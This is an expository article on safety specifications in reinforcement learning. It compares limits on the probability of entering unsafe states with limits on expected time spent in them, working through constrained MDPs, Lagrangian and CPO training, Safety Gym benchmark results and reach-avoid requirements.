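# Safety specifications in reinforcement learning: the probability of entering unsafe states versus the expected time spent in them

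## Agents, policies and unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total reward. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The method suits problems where the goal is easy to define but hard to achieve. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives winning at chess as an example. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, data-centre cooling, finance, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models among its uses.

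A robot trained only on a reward for deliveries will go through a group of pedestrians if the shortest route runs there. Safe reinforcement learning marks some states as unsafe and limits the agent's contact with them. Two limits are common. One caps the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during a run, and the other caps the average time it spends in unsafe states. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two limits are not equivalent. For example, a robot can keep its average time in a forbidden area down to one step in a hundred and still enter that area on every run.

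### The decision process

The usual model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves to the next state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). For a warehouse robot, the state might include its position, speed, load and battery charge, as well as the positions of nearby people, and the action might be a steering angle and a motor setting.

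"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on how the state is described more than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The robot's position alone is not enough, because when the robot is rolling, its next position also depends on its speed. Adding speed to the state fixes this. An MDP also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which real sensors rarely allow.

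Under the textbook's definition, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including the robot's own motors, wheels and battery. The agent is then little more than its policy, the rule for choosing actions. If a wheel slips and carries the robot into an unsafe state, the slip is part of the environment's randomness, but it still counts when measuring how safe the policy is.

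The policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each available action a in each state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

An episode is one run from start to finish, with steps numbered from 0 to the horizon T, so a run of 100 steps has T = 99. If an episode finishes early, say because the robot has delivered everything, the textbook adds an extra state that leads only to itself and yields no reward, and the episode stays there until the horizon. This extra state changes none of the quantities below as long as the designer counts it as safe.

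A starting distribution μ, a policy and an environment together fix the probability of every possible trajectory:

p(s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T, a_T) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_T | s_T)

Training can change only the π factors. All probabilities and averages below are over trajectories drawn this way. "This robot stays safe with probability 0.99" is therefore a claim about a particular combination of policy, environment and starting conditions, and it can become false if the warehouse changes, even if the policy stays the same.

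### Returns and values

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. Because the return varies from episode to episode, standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. This approach rests on what the textbook calls the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The reward has to be chosen carefully. For example, the textbook warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game.

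Many algorithms multiply later rewards by increasing powers of a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and favours rewards that come sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step. If the horizon is known and finite, discounting is unnecessary and γ can be 1.

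Discounting seems more of a problem when the sum counts unsafe steps instead of rewards. At γ = 0.99, the hundredth step of an episode has a weight of about 0.37, so an accident there counts for little more than a third as much as the same accident at the start. Wachi and colleagues include a discount factor in their general definition of expected time in unsafe states, but the definitions here omit it, so every unsafe step counts the same.

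The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent follows a given policy. Values obey a recursion, because the return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ ranges over the possible next states. In words, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states.

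A small example from the textbook illustrates the equation. An agent moves on a five-by-five grid, going north, south, east or west with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. The centre cell's four neighbours have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, and a move out of the centre earns no reward. The neighbours' values average 0.75, and 0.9 × 0.75 is 0.675, which rounds to the centre cell's value of 0.7.

The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so averaging over them one by one is impractical. The Bellman equation requires only one average over the possible next steps for each state. In an episode of fixed length, the value also depends on the number of steps left, so the values are computed backwards. The values at step T are the expected last rewards, the values at step T − 1 follow from those, and so on down to step 0. When the transition probabilities are unknown,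 as they usually are, learning algorithms estimate the values from sampled episodes.

All of this holds because the return is a sum with one term per step. Any other sum over steps, including the number of steps an agent spends in unsafe states, obeys the same kind of equation.

### Unsafe states and the count N

The designer marks a set of states as undesirable, called the unsafe set U. For a mobile robot, U might contain every state in which the robot touches an obstacle, and for a power grid, every state with an unstable voltage. The designer can use U to specify a hazard only if the state description includes the information needed to identify it. For example, to mark states in which a robot moves too fast near a person, the state must include the robot's speed and its distance from the person.

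The time in unsafe states, N, is the number of steps of one episode that the agent spends in U:

N = 1[s₀ ∈ U] + 1[s₁ ∈ U] + … + 1[s_T ∈ U]

Each bracket is 1 if the state at that step is in U and 0 otherwise. N ranges from 0, when the whole episode is safe, to T + 1, when every state is in U. Ideally, N would be 0 in every episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call that aim ambitious and instead seek a guarantee that holds with high probability.

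Since the trajectory is random, N is random too. Each policy determines the distribution of N, which is the list of probabilities that N equals 0, 1, 2 and so on up to T + 1. Both common definitions of safety summarize this distribution.

The entry probability, P(N ≥ 1), is the probability that an episode enters U at least once. It equals 1 − P(N = 0), so it does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided between short and long stays. An entry-probability limit requires P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ for a chosen tolerance δ. It is often used in reach-avoid tasks, where the agent must also reach a target. Chen and colleagues state the same requirement in terms of a safe set. They define a policy as (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state is in the safe set at every step from 0 to T.

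The expected time, E[N], is the average of N over episodes, 1 · P(N = 1) + 2 · P(N = 2) + …. It depends on the whole distribution of N, but a few long stays and many short ones can give the same average. An expected-time limit requires E[N] ≤ d for a chosen budget d. This is the basic case of a constrained MDP, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost under a limit. The threshold δ is a probability, but d is a number of steps. If an engineer doubles a controller's decision rate, a two-second stay in U takes up twice as many steps, so the same d becomes twice as strict.

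N does not record how the unsafe steps in an episode are grouped. Ten separate one-step visits and one unbroken stay of ten steps both give N = 10, though they may be quite different events for a person standing in the robot's way. Neither of the two common definitions captures this difference. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes a measure that does, the expected maximum number of consecutive unsafe steps, and applies it to behaviour during training.

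### Three policies for a warehouse robot

For example, suppose a warehouse robot works in episodes of 100 steps, and the unsafe states U are those in which it is inside a pedestrian zone. The return is the total work completed, without discounting. Training has produced three candidate policies.

Policy A crosses a corner of the pedestrian zone in every episode, spending exactly one step there. Policy B avoids the zone in 98% of episodes but gets stuck in it for 50 steps in the other 2%. Policy C takes a slow route and enters the zone for a single step in 1% of episodes.

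| Policy | Distribution of N | Entry probability P(N ≥ 1) | Expected time E[N] | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in every episode | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0 in 98% of episodes, 50 in 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 × 50 = 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 in 99% of episodes, 1 in 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 6 |

A and B have the same expected time in the pedestrian zone, one step per episode, but A is fifty times as likely to enter it in a given episode. Over 1,000 episodes, each would spend about 1,000 steps there, spread over 1,000 separate entries for A and about 20 for B. C would enter about 10 times and spend about 10 steps there in total, but it has the lowest return.

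Policies A and B illustrate two objections to expected-cost limits in the literature. Chen and colleagues object that such a limit can accept a violation in every trajectory, as with policy A, as long as the total stays within the limit. This makes it unsuitable when even one collision is unacceptable. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, worry that an average can hide rare trajectories with a very high cost, as with policy B. They propose limiting the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold.

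The probability that time in the unsafe zone exceeds a threshold is a third summary of the same distribution. With a threshold of ten steps, this probability is 0 for A, 0.02 for B and 0 for C, so A looks as safe as C. With a threshold of zero, it equals the probability of entering the zone, and A is the worst of the three. B is less likely than A to enter the zone but has much longer stays, so which of them is safer depends on whether the harm comes from entering the zone or from remaining in it.

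Designers impose such a requirement as a separate limit because a hand-chosen penalty subtracted from the reward sets only the rate at which the agent trades work for safety. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) points out that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety, and that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour while too large a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) adds that each guess at the penalty can require a full training run, and that in some problems no fixed penalty leads to the best policy within the limit. It also notes that lowering the penalty relaxes the requirement while appearing to be routine tuning.

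## Limiting the expected time in unsafe states

To write an expected-time limit as a constrained MDP, the designer gives the training algorithm two signals at every step. One is the usual reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The other is a cost that equals 1 if sₜ is in U and 0 otherwise. The total cost of an episode is then N, and the problem becomes:

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] over policies π, subject to E[N] ≤ d

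Constrained MDPs can use any cost function and several limits at once. Ray and colleagues call them the de facto standard in constrained reinforcement learning and credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Their experiments use the form above, with costs of 0 or 1 and no discounting.

### What the budget d measures

The literature adds up unsafe steps in three different ways, and the meaning of d changes with each.

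| Form | Requirement | Unit of d | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | E[Σₜ 1[sₜ ∈ U]] ≤ d, for t from 0 to T | steps per episode | T + 1 |
| Discounted | E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1[sₜ ∈ U]] ≤ d, for t from 0 onwards | discounted steps | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Long-run average | the average of 1[sₜ ∈ U] over ever longer runs is at most d | fraction of time | 1 |

Discounting gives later steps less weight. Policy B sometimes gets stuck in the pedestrian zone for 50 steps, and at γ = 0.99 these add up to 39.5 if they come first in the episode and 23.9 if they come last. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) relate the discounted sum to an undiscounted count over an episode whose random length averages 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

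A budget in discounted steps is hard to interpret, so some papers rescale it. *TRC* (2023) writes the discounted limit as d/(1 − γ), which makes d a rate per step. With γ = 0.99, a d of 0.01 allows a discounted total of 1, which is the expected total for an agent with a 1% chance of being in U at every step.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses long-run averages. These suit a patrol robot that never stops, but temporary behaviour has no effect on them. If a robot spends its first thousand steps among pedestrians and then stays away forever, the long-run average of its time among them is 0.

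### Counting visits

In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation lets an algorithm choose the best action in each state from the values of the next states alone. This no longer works when the expected total number of unsafe steps is limited, because whether the robot can take a risky shortcut in one state depends on how many unsafe steps its policy takes elsewhere. The classical solution is to optimise over how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there.

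For a given policy, let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a:

x(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ · P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² · P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

This table is the policy's occupancy measure. (Some authors multiply it by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1.) Each visit to a pair (s, a) earns r(s, a) on average, so the expected return is the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs. The expected time in unsafe states is the sum of x(s, a) over the pairs with s in U. Both are linear in x but not in the policy, because changing the action probabilities in one state alters how often the agent reaches other states.

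Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. With that condition added, the whole problem is a linear program:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a), for every state s′
- Σ x(s, a) ≤ d, summed over all actions and over the states in U
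- x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every s and a

Standard software solves such programs exactly. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* convert a solution x into a policy that, in each visited state s, takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in that state. The same construction works for a fixed horizon without discounting if the state includes the step number.

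For the textbook's five-by-five grid, with four actions per cell, the linear program needs only 100 variables, 25 flow equations and one safety limit. But a robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, 2018) uses the linear program to prove that the best value of a finite approximation converges to that of the original problem as the approximation gets finer. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, however, so for most robots the linear program is a theoretical tool, and training relies on sampled episodes.

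### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose the warehouse robot makes a single choice at the start of each episode. It can cross a corner of the pedestrian zone, which puts it in an unsafe state for one step and gives a return of 10, or take a detour, which avoids the zone and gives a return of 6. The budget is d = 0.25 expected unsafe steps per episode. Always crossing exceeds this budget, and always taking the detour uses none of it. The best policy crosses with probability 0.25, so its expected time in the zone is 0.25 steps and its expected return is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.

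The linear program shows how much an optimal policy may need to randomise. If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints, not counting x ≥ 0. Without the safety limit, there is one constraint per state. Each visited state has at least one positive variable, so if the agent visits every state, each has exactly one and the policy is deterministic. The safety limit adds one constraint, which allows one more positive variable. Some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

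*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves a similar bound for problems that mix several discount factors: randomisation adds no more actions than there are constraints.

A limit on expected time in unsafe states allows a controller to toss a coin to decide whether to drive among pedestrians, and in this example doing so increases the return by 1. An engineer may still be uncomfortable with such a controller.

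### Prices and the duality gap

Instead of enforcing the limit directly, an algorithm can charge a price λ ≥ 0 for every unsafe step. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, and it turns the problem into the maximisation of the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[return] − λ · (E[N] − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for all policies, so the best policy maximises an ordinary reward, r − λ · 1[s ∈ U]. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for this policy.

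Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches for a given λ. D(λ) is never below the best return within the limit, because the extra term in L never lowers the value of a policy that meets the limit. The dual problem is to minimize D(λ) over λ. The duality gap is the difference, if any, between this minimum and the best return within the limit.

In the warehouse example, always crossing gives L = 10 − 0.75λ and always taking the detour gives L = 6 + 0.25λ. D(λ) is the larger of the two. It is smallest at λ = 4, where both equal 7. The coin-tossing policy also has a return of 7, so the gap is zero. If the designer allowed only deterministic policies, the best return within the limit would be 6 and the gap would be 1.

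Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this holds generally for the discounted form when the rewards are bounded. The result is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. Their proof goes through the occupancy measure:

1. Take the best policy for a budget d₁ and the best policy for a budget d₂, and average their occupancy measures with any weights.
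2. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so the average is itself the occupancy measure of some policy.
3. Return and cost are linear in x, so this policy has the weighted average of the two returns and of the two costs.
4. The best achievable return, plotted against the budget, therefore never dips below the straight line between two of its points. In other words, it is concave, and a standard theorem of convex analysis then closes the gap.

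For the warehouse robot, the plot is the line 6 + 4d up to d = 1, after which it stays at 10. The slope of the rising part, 4, is the optimal λ. More generally, the optimal λ measures how much extra return the agent could earn if the designer allowed one more unsafe step per episode.

The theorem requires Slater's condition, which here means that some policy keeps the expected time in U strictly below the budget d. A budget of d = 0 never satisfies this condition, since the expected time in U cannot be negative. Altman had already derived a dual linear program in the 1990s, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, and shown that it has no duality gap under suitable conditions.

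A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if it can approximate any policy to within ε, the occupancy measure changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the duality gap stays small when ε is small. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the change is 100ε. The result also assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, which gradient training of a neural network does not guarantee.

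At λ = 4, crossing, taking the detour, and every mixture of the two are equally good once the penalty is subtracted. An agent trained with exactly the right penalty therefore has no reason to settle on a crossing probability of 0.25, and could end up crossing every time.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a monitoring task in which an agent moves between three locations. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two of them, and as much time as possible at the third. The agent can solve the task by choosing between the available moves with equal probability, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that it learns this policy. A zero duality gap therefore means that the right weighting gives the value of the best achievable return, but training with that weighting may not produce the best policy.

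### Training with an adjustable price

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the usual algorithms adjust it while the policy learns. The best known is PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. One round of training goes roughly as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and record the reward and the cost of every step.
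2. Fit two neural networks, known as critics. One estimates the expected future reward from each state, the other the expected future cost.
3. For each recorded step, use the critics to compute a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c. These measure how much more reward or cost the chosen action leads to than the policy's average in that state.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that actions with a high A_r − λA_c become more likely. PPO clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities, which removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one round.
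5. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d)), where C is the average cost per episode in the batch and η is a step size.

The penalty λ for each unsafe step rises when the robot spends more time in U than the limit allows and falls when it spends less. If the limit is so loose that the best unconstrained policy meets it, λ falls to zero and training no longer penalizes time in U. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising for as long as training lasts.

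### Constrained policy optimization

Adjusting λ bit by bit has an obvious weakness: the policies along the way may break the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to meet it, at least approximately. This matters if the robot learns in a real factory. Their method, CPO, chooses each new policy by solving a small constrained problem around the current policy π_k:

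maximise E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to

- J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d
- average KL divergence between the new and the old policy ≤ δ

J_c(π_k) is the current policy's expected discounted cost, and the second term is the predicted change in that cost from the update. The averages use states from the current policy's episodes and actions from the new policy. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Capping it keeps the new policy in a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy in which the prediction should be accurate.

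Even this small problem takes too much computation to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO therefore approximates the reward and cost by linear functions of the weights and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. The approximate problem also has a Lagrange multiplier, but CPO computes it afresh at every update, so it carries no lag from earlier updates. CPO then shortens the step if it would break the limit as estimated from the sampled data. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no step within the trust region can fix it, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

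Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The guarantee is weak in practice. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400 times ε. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100 at that γ, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07.

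Their experimental results looked better than the bound. They trained simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, to run in a circle without leaving a safe region or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Each step in an unsafe state added 1 to the cost. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task. A method that gradually adjusted λ usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. On the ant's circle task, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the ant learned to run, around iteration 350, and then spiked until λ had risen enough to bring it down. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but could greatly reduce reward.

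In most of these runs, CPO constrained the 0-or-1 cost plus the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. A model learned during training provided this estimate. The added term gave the agent a warning signal before it reached the unsafe region, and almost entirely made up for CPO's approximation errors. The constraint still applied to the total over time, so it was a stricter limit on expected cost, not a limit on the probability of entry.

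### Why the definition is convenient

The definition is popular mostly because N, like the return, is a sum over steps. An ordinary critic can therefore learn the expected future cost, and the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the policy's weights has the same form as the gradient of the return. Wachi and colleagues point out that if reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of r + λc is the value of r plus λ times the value of c. This lets a Lagrangian method reuse existing code almost unchanged.

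In their paper on safe policies, Paternain and colleagues start from a different requirement, that the agent remain in a safe set for the whole episode with high probability. An agent can estimate this probability by counting safe episodes, but the researchers see no straightforward way to optimise a policy against it when the transition probabilities are unknown. They therefore replace it with a sum of the probabilities of being safe at each step. Each of these is the expected value of a signal that is 1 when the agent is safe and 0 otherwise, so standard algorithms can optimise the sum.

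Additive costs also give a denser training signal. Suppose an untrained robot spends 40 steps of every episode in the pedestrian zone, and a small change in its policy reduces this to 30. E[N] falls by a quarter, so the update reinforces the change. The entry probability stays at 1, so an algorithm that used only whether each episode was safe would get no signal from the improvement. Early in training, when almost every episode is unsafe, this difference can determine whether the agent learns anything about safety.

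### Oscillation, averages and the choice of d

The warehouse example also shows how λ can oscillate. Suppose d is still 0.25, the step size η is 1.2, λ has reached 3.9, and the robot always learns the best policy for the current λ. The robot crosses when λ is below 4, so the cost is 1 and λ rises by 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, to 4.8. The detour is now better, so the cost is 0 and λ falls by 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3 per round, to 4.5, 4.2 and 3.9. Then the robot crosses again and the cycle repeats.

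Over each cycle of four rounds, the cost averages exactly 0.25 and the return 7, the best possible. But no single round's policy achieves these values. If the engineer stops training and installs the latest policy, the robot will either cross every time, at four times the budget, or never cross.

Real training is less clear-cut, since neural networks change gradually and tend to produce random policies anyway, but the mechanism is similar. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is often too high by the time the policy complies. The agent then becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the violations return. A smaller step size reduces these swings but keeps the policy over the limit for longer each time.

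Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that the agent should keep updating λ after training. Their policy takes λ as an extra input, and the deployed agent updates it from its own recent record. Under their assumptions, the long-run average then meets the requirement with probability one, and the reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far any single step's reward can be from its target. The guarantee covers the whole run but not any particular stretch of it. A warehouse robot operated this way would cross the zone in one episode out of four, and the other three would keep its average within the limit.

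Choosing the limit d is a separate difficulty. A limit is easier to state than a penalty weight, because a designer can say what 25 unsafe steps per episode means, but it is much harder to justify choosing 25 rather than 5. The right value depends on how much harm each unsafe step does, the length of the episode and the controller's decision rate. Ray and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold out of their environments and treat choosing it as the human designer's responsibility.

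Many papers set a limit d on the discounted cost but report the average undiscounted cost per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1, the undiscounted total in an episode of 1,000 steps can reach 1,000, while the discounted total stays below 100 at γ = 0.99. The same d could therefore be strict for the undiscounted total but loose for the discounted one.

### Safety Gym

In November 2019 Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that became the usual test for algorithms of this kind. It has three robots: a point that can turn and move, a car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling third, and a four-legged machine named Doggo. Each must reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards such as forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Eighteen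 of the environments contain hazards. Each step with any unsafe interaction adds 1 to the episode's cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so a policy meets the limit if it is unsafe in at most 2.5% of steps on average.

The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that plain PPO, which ignores costs, scores 1. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends.

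| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed about 97% or more of the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return and more than half of the excess cost. This nearly reverses the 2017 result and surprised the team, which included CPO's lead author, Joshua Achiam. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety-Gymnasium* that CPO's approximations can sometimes lead to bad policy updates. Whatever the cause, CPO's theorem about each update did not ensure that it met the constraint on these harder tasks.

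### Safety-Gymnasium and the methods of 2025 and 2026

Safety-Gymnasium is the successor to Safety Gym, with more robots, camera-based tasks and teams of agents. Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments, again with a cost limit of 25. The results depended heavily on the kind of task. On six velocity tasks, in which a simulated body must run without going too fast, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost by 98% and the reward by 45% relative to plain PPO.

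Results were worse on the navigation tasks. According to the paper's table, PPO-Lagrangian ended above the limit on 6 of the 20 tasks and CPO on 12. On one task, in which a racing car must press buttons, all eight constrained algorithms exceeded the limit and earned almost no reward. According to the text, every safe algorithm stayed within the limit on the velocity tasks, but the table shows exceptions, such as TRPO-Lagrangian at 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid.

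PPO-Lagrangian also oscillated more than CPO during training, spending more time both far above and far below the limit. A variant that adjusts λ with a PID controller spent less time far above the limit. The controller responds to the size, accumulated total and trend of an error.

More recent methods mostly try to make the corrections faster or steadier. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduced C-TRPO, which reshapes CPO's trust region so that it contains only policies within the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the adjustable λ but adds a second term to the penalty coefficient whenever the policy exceeds the limit. This term grows with the size of the violation, but shrinks when the cost is very sensitive to the policy's weights, because a strong correction would then overshoot. The term vanishes once the policy complies, so the method does not change which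 policies are optimal.

They compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each and a limit of 25. CSPO's average cost at the end of training was under the limit on all nine. PPO-Lagrangian was over it on four, mostly by a small margin, and C-TRPO on three. On a task in which the point robot drives to a series of goals, the figures were:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost (limit 25) |
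|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| CPO | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| C-TRPO | 19.3 | 24.8 |
| PID-controlled λ | 6.4 | 25.1 |

On the HalfCheetah running task, the PID method and another older algorithm, FOCOPS, earned about 40% more return than CSPO while staying within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, now seven years old, often came close to CSPO. On the ant task it earned 3,134 to CSPO's 3,232, also within the limit. This looks like steady refinement of one approach, and the work continues. *SGPC* (2026), from November, proposes a policy constraint meant to stabilise off-policy training, in which the agent also learns from data that earlier policies collected.

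On all four navigation tasks, CSPO's average cost was between 23.4 and 24.4. A good algorithm for this problem uses nearly the whole budget wherever unsafe steps help it earn reward, and it ranks higher on the benchmark for doing so. The averages do not show whether every episode had about 24 unsafe steps or a few episodes had most of them.

### Language models

The same form is also used outside robotics. Wachi and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a method Dai and colleagues published in 2023, as a representative way to balance the helpfulness of a language model's answers against their harmfulness. It trains one model of human judgements to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises expected helpfulness while an adjustable λ keeps the expected harm score under a limit. This limit applies to a learned score for a whole answer rather than a count of steps in U, so the budget d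 is in the units of that score and is only as meaningful as the model that produces the score.

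## Limiting the probability of ever entering an unsafe state

An episode is clean if it never enters U. The entry-probability limit caps the fraction of episodes that are not clean, and over a finite horizon T it requires

P(sₜ ∈ U for some t from 0 to T) ≤ δ

For an infinite horizon, t runs over all steps from 0 onwards, and the probability is the limit of the finite-horizon probabilities as T goes to infinity.

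### The choice of horizon

The entry probability can only rise as the horizon gets longer, so a value of δ means little without a stated horizon. Suppose the warehouse robot has a 0.001 chance of entering the pedestrian zone at every step, whatever it has done before. Its entry probability is about 0.095 over 100 steps, 0.63 over 1,000 steps and 1 over an infinite horizon. An eight-hour shift with one decision per second has 28,800 steps. To keep the entry probability at 0.01 over such a shift, the robot's risk per step would have to be about one in 2.9 million.

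An agent cannot meet an infinite-horizon limit with δ below 1 if its risk per step never falls below some fixed positive level. Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) point out in *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* that a stochastic system that runs forever will, in general, almost surely leave any bounded region it is supposed to stay in. They therefore study recovery policies, which bring the system back to the safe states. An infinite horizon still makes sense when every episode eventually ends, or when the agent can reach a place where it is permanently safe, such as a charging bay.

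Unlike the budget d, the tolerance δ keeps its meaning when the controller's decision rate changes. With an eight-hour horizon, δ is always the allowed fraction of shifts in which the system enters an unsafe state, although a faster controller may detect a few brief entries that a slower one missed between steps.

### Avoiding is easier than arriving

A robot that stays in its charging bay has zero probability of entering an unsafe state over any horizon, so it meets any limit on that probability or on the expected time spent in unsafe states. A reward for deliveries gives the robot a reason to leave the bay, but it does not guarantee any particular probability of a delivery.

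A reach-avoid requirement makes the task part of the specification. The designer marks a target set G, such as the states in which the robot is at the loading dock, and requires that

P(sₜ ∈ G for some t ≤ T, with no state in U up to step t) ≥ q

for a chosen threshold q. The robot in the charging bay now scores 0, the worst possible value. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, use the same definition in continuous time, with G and U disjoint, and apply it to a drifting car.

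Two examples of undesirable robot behavior help distinguish four similar-sounding requirements in the literature. In the first, the robot never leaves its bay, and in the second, it delivers its load safely and then drives among the pedestrians.

| Requirement | What it demands | Robot that never moves | Robot that delivers, then enters U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | no state in U at any step up to T | passes | fails |
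| Reach-avoid | a state in G at some step, and none in U up to then | fails | passes |
| Reach, avoid and stay | every state in G from some step on, and none in U at any step | fails | fails |
| Minimum-cost reach-avoid | the lowest expected cost among policies with a reach-avoid probability of at least q | fails | can pass |

The second robot passes the reach-avoid test because nothing after its first arrival in G counts. This is a serious gap if people work around the loading dock. Gong, Li and Herbert (2025), in *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets*, make the same criticism of the original form of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for computing which states allow an agent to reach a goal safely. The original form guarantees nothing after the agent reaches the goal or the horizon passes. They study a stronger requirement, in which the agent must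 also settle at a chosen point.

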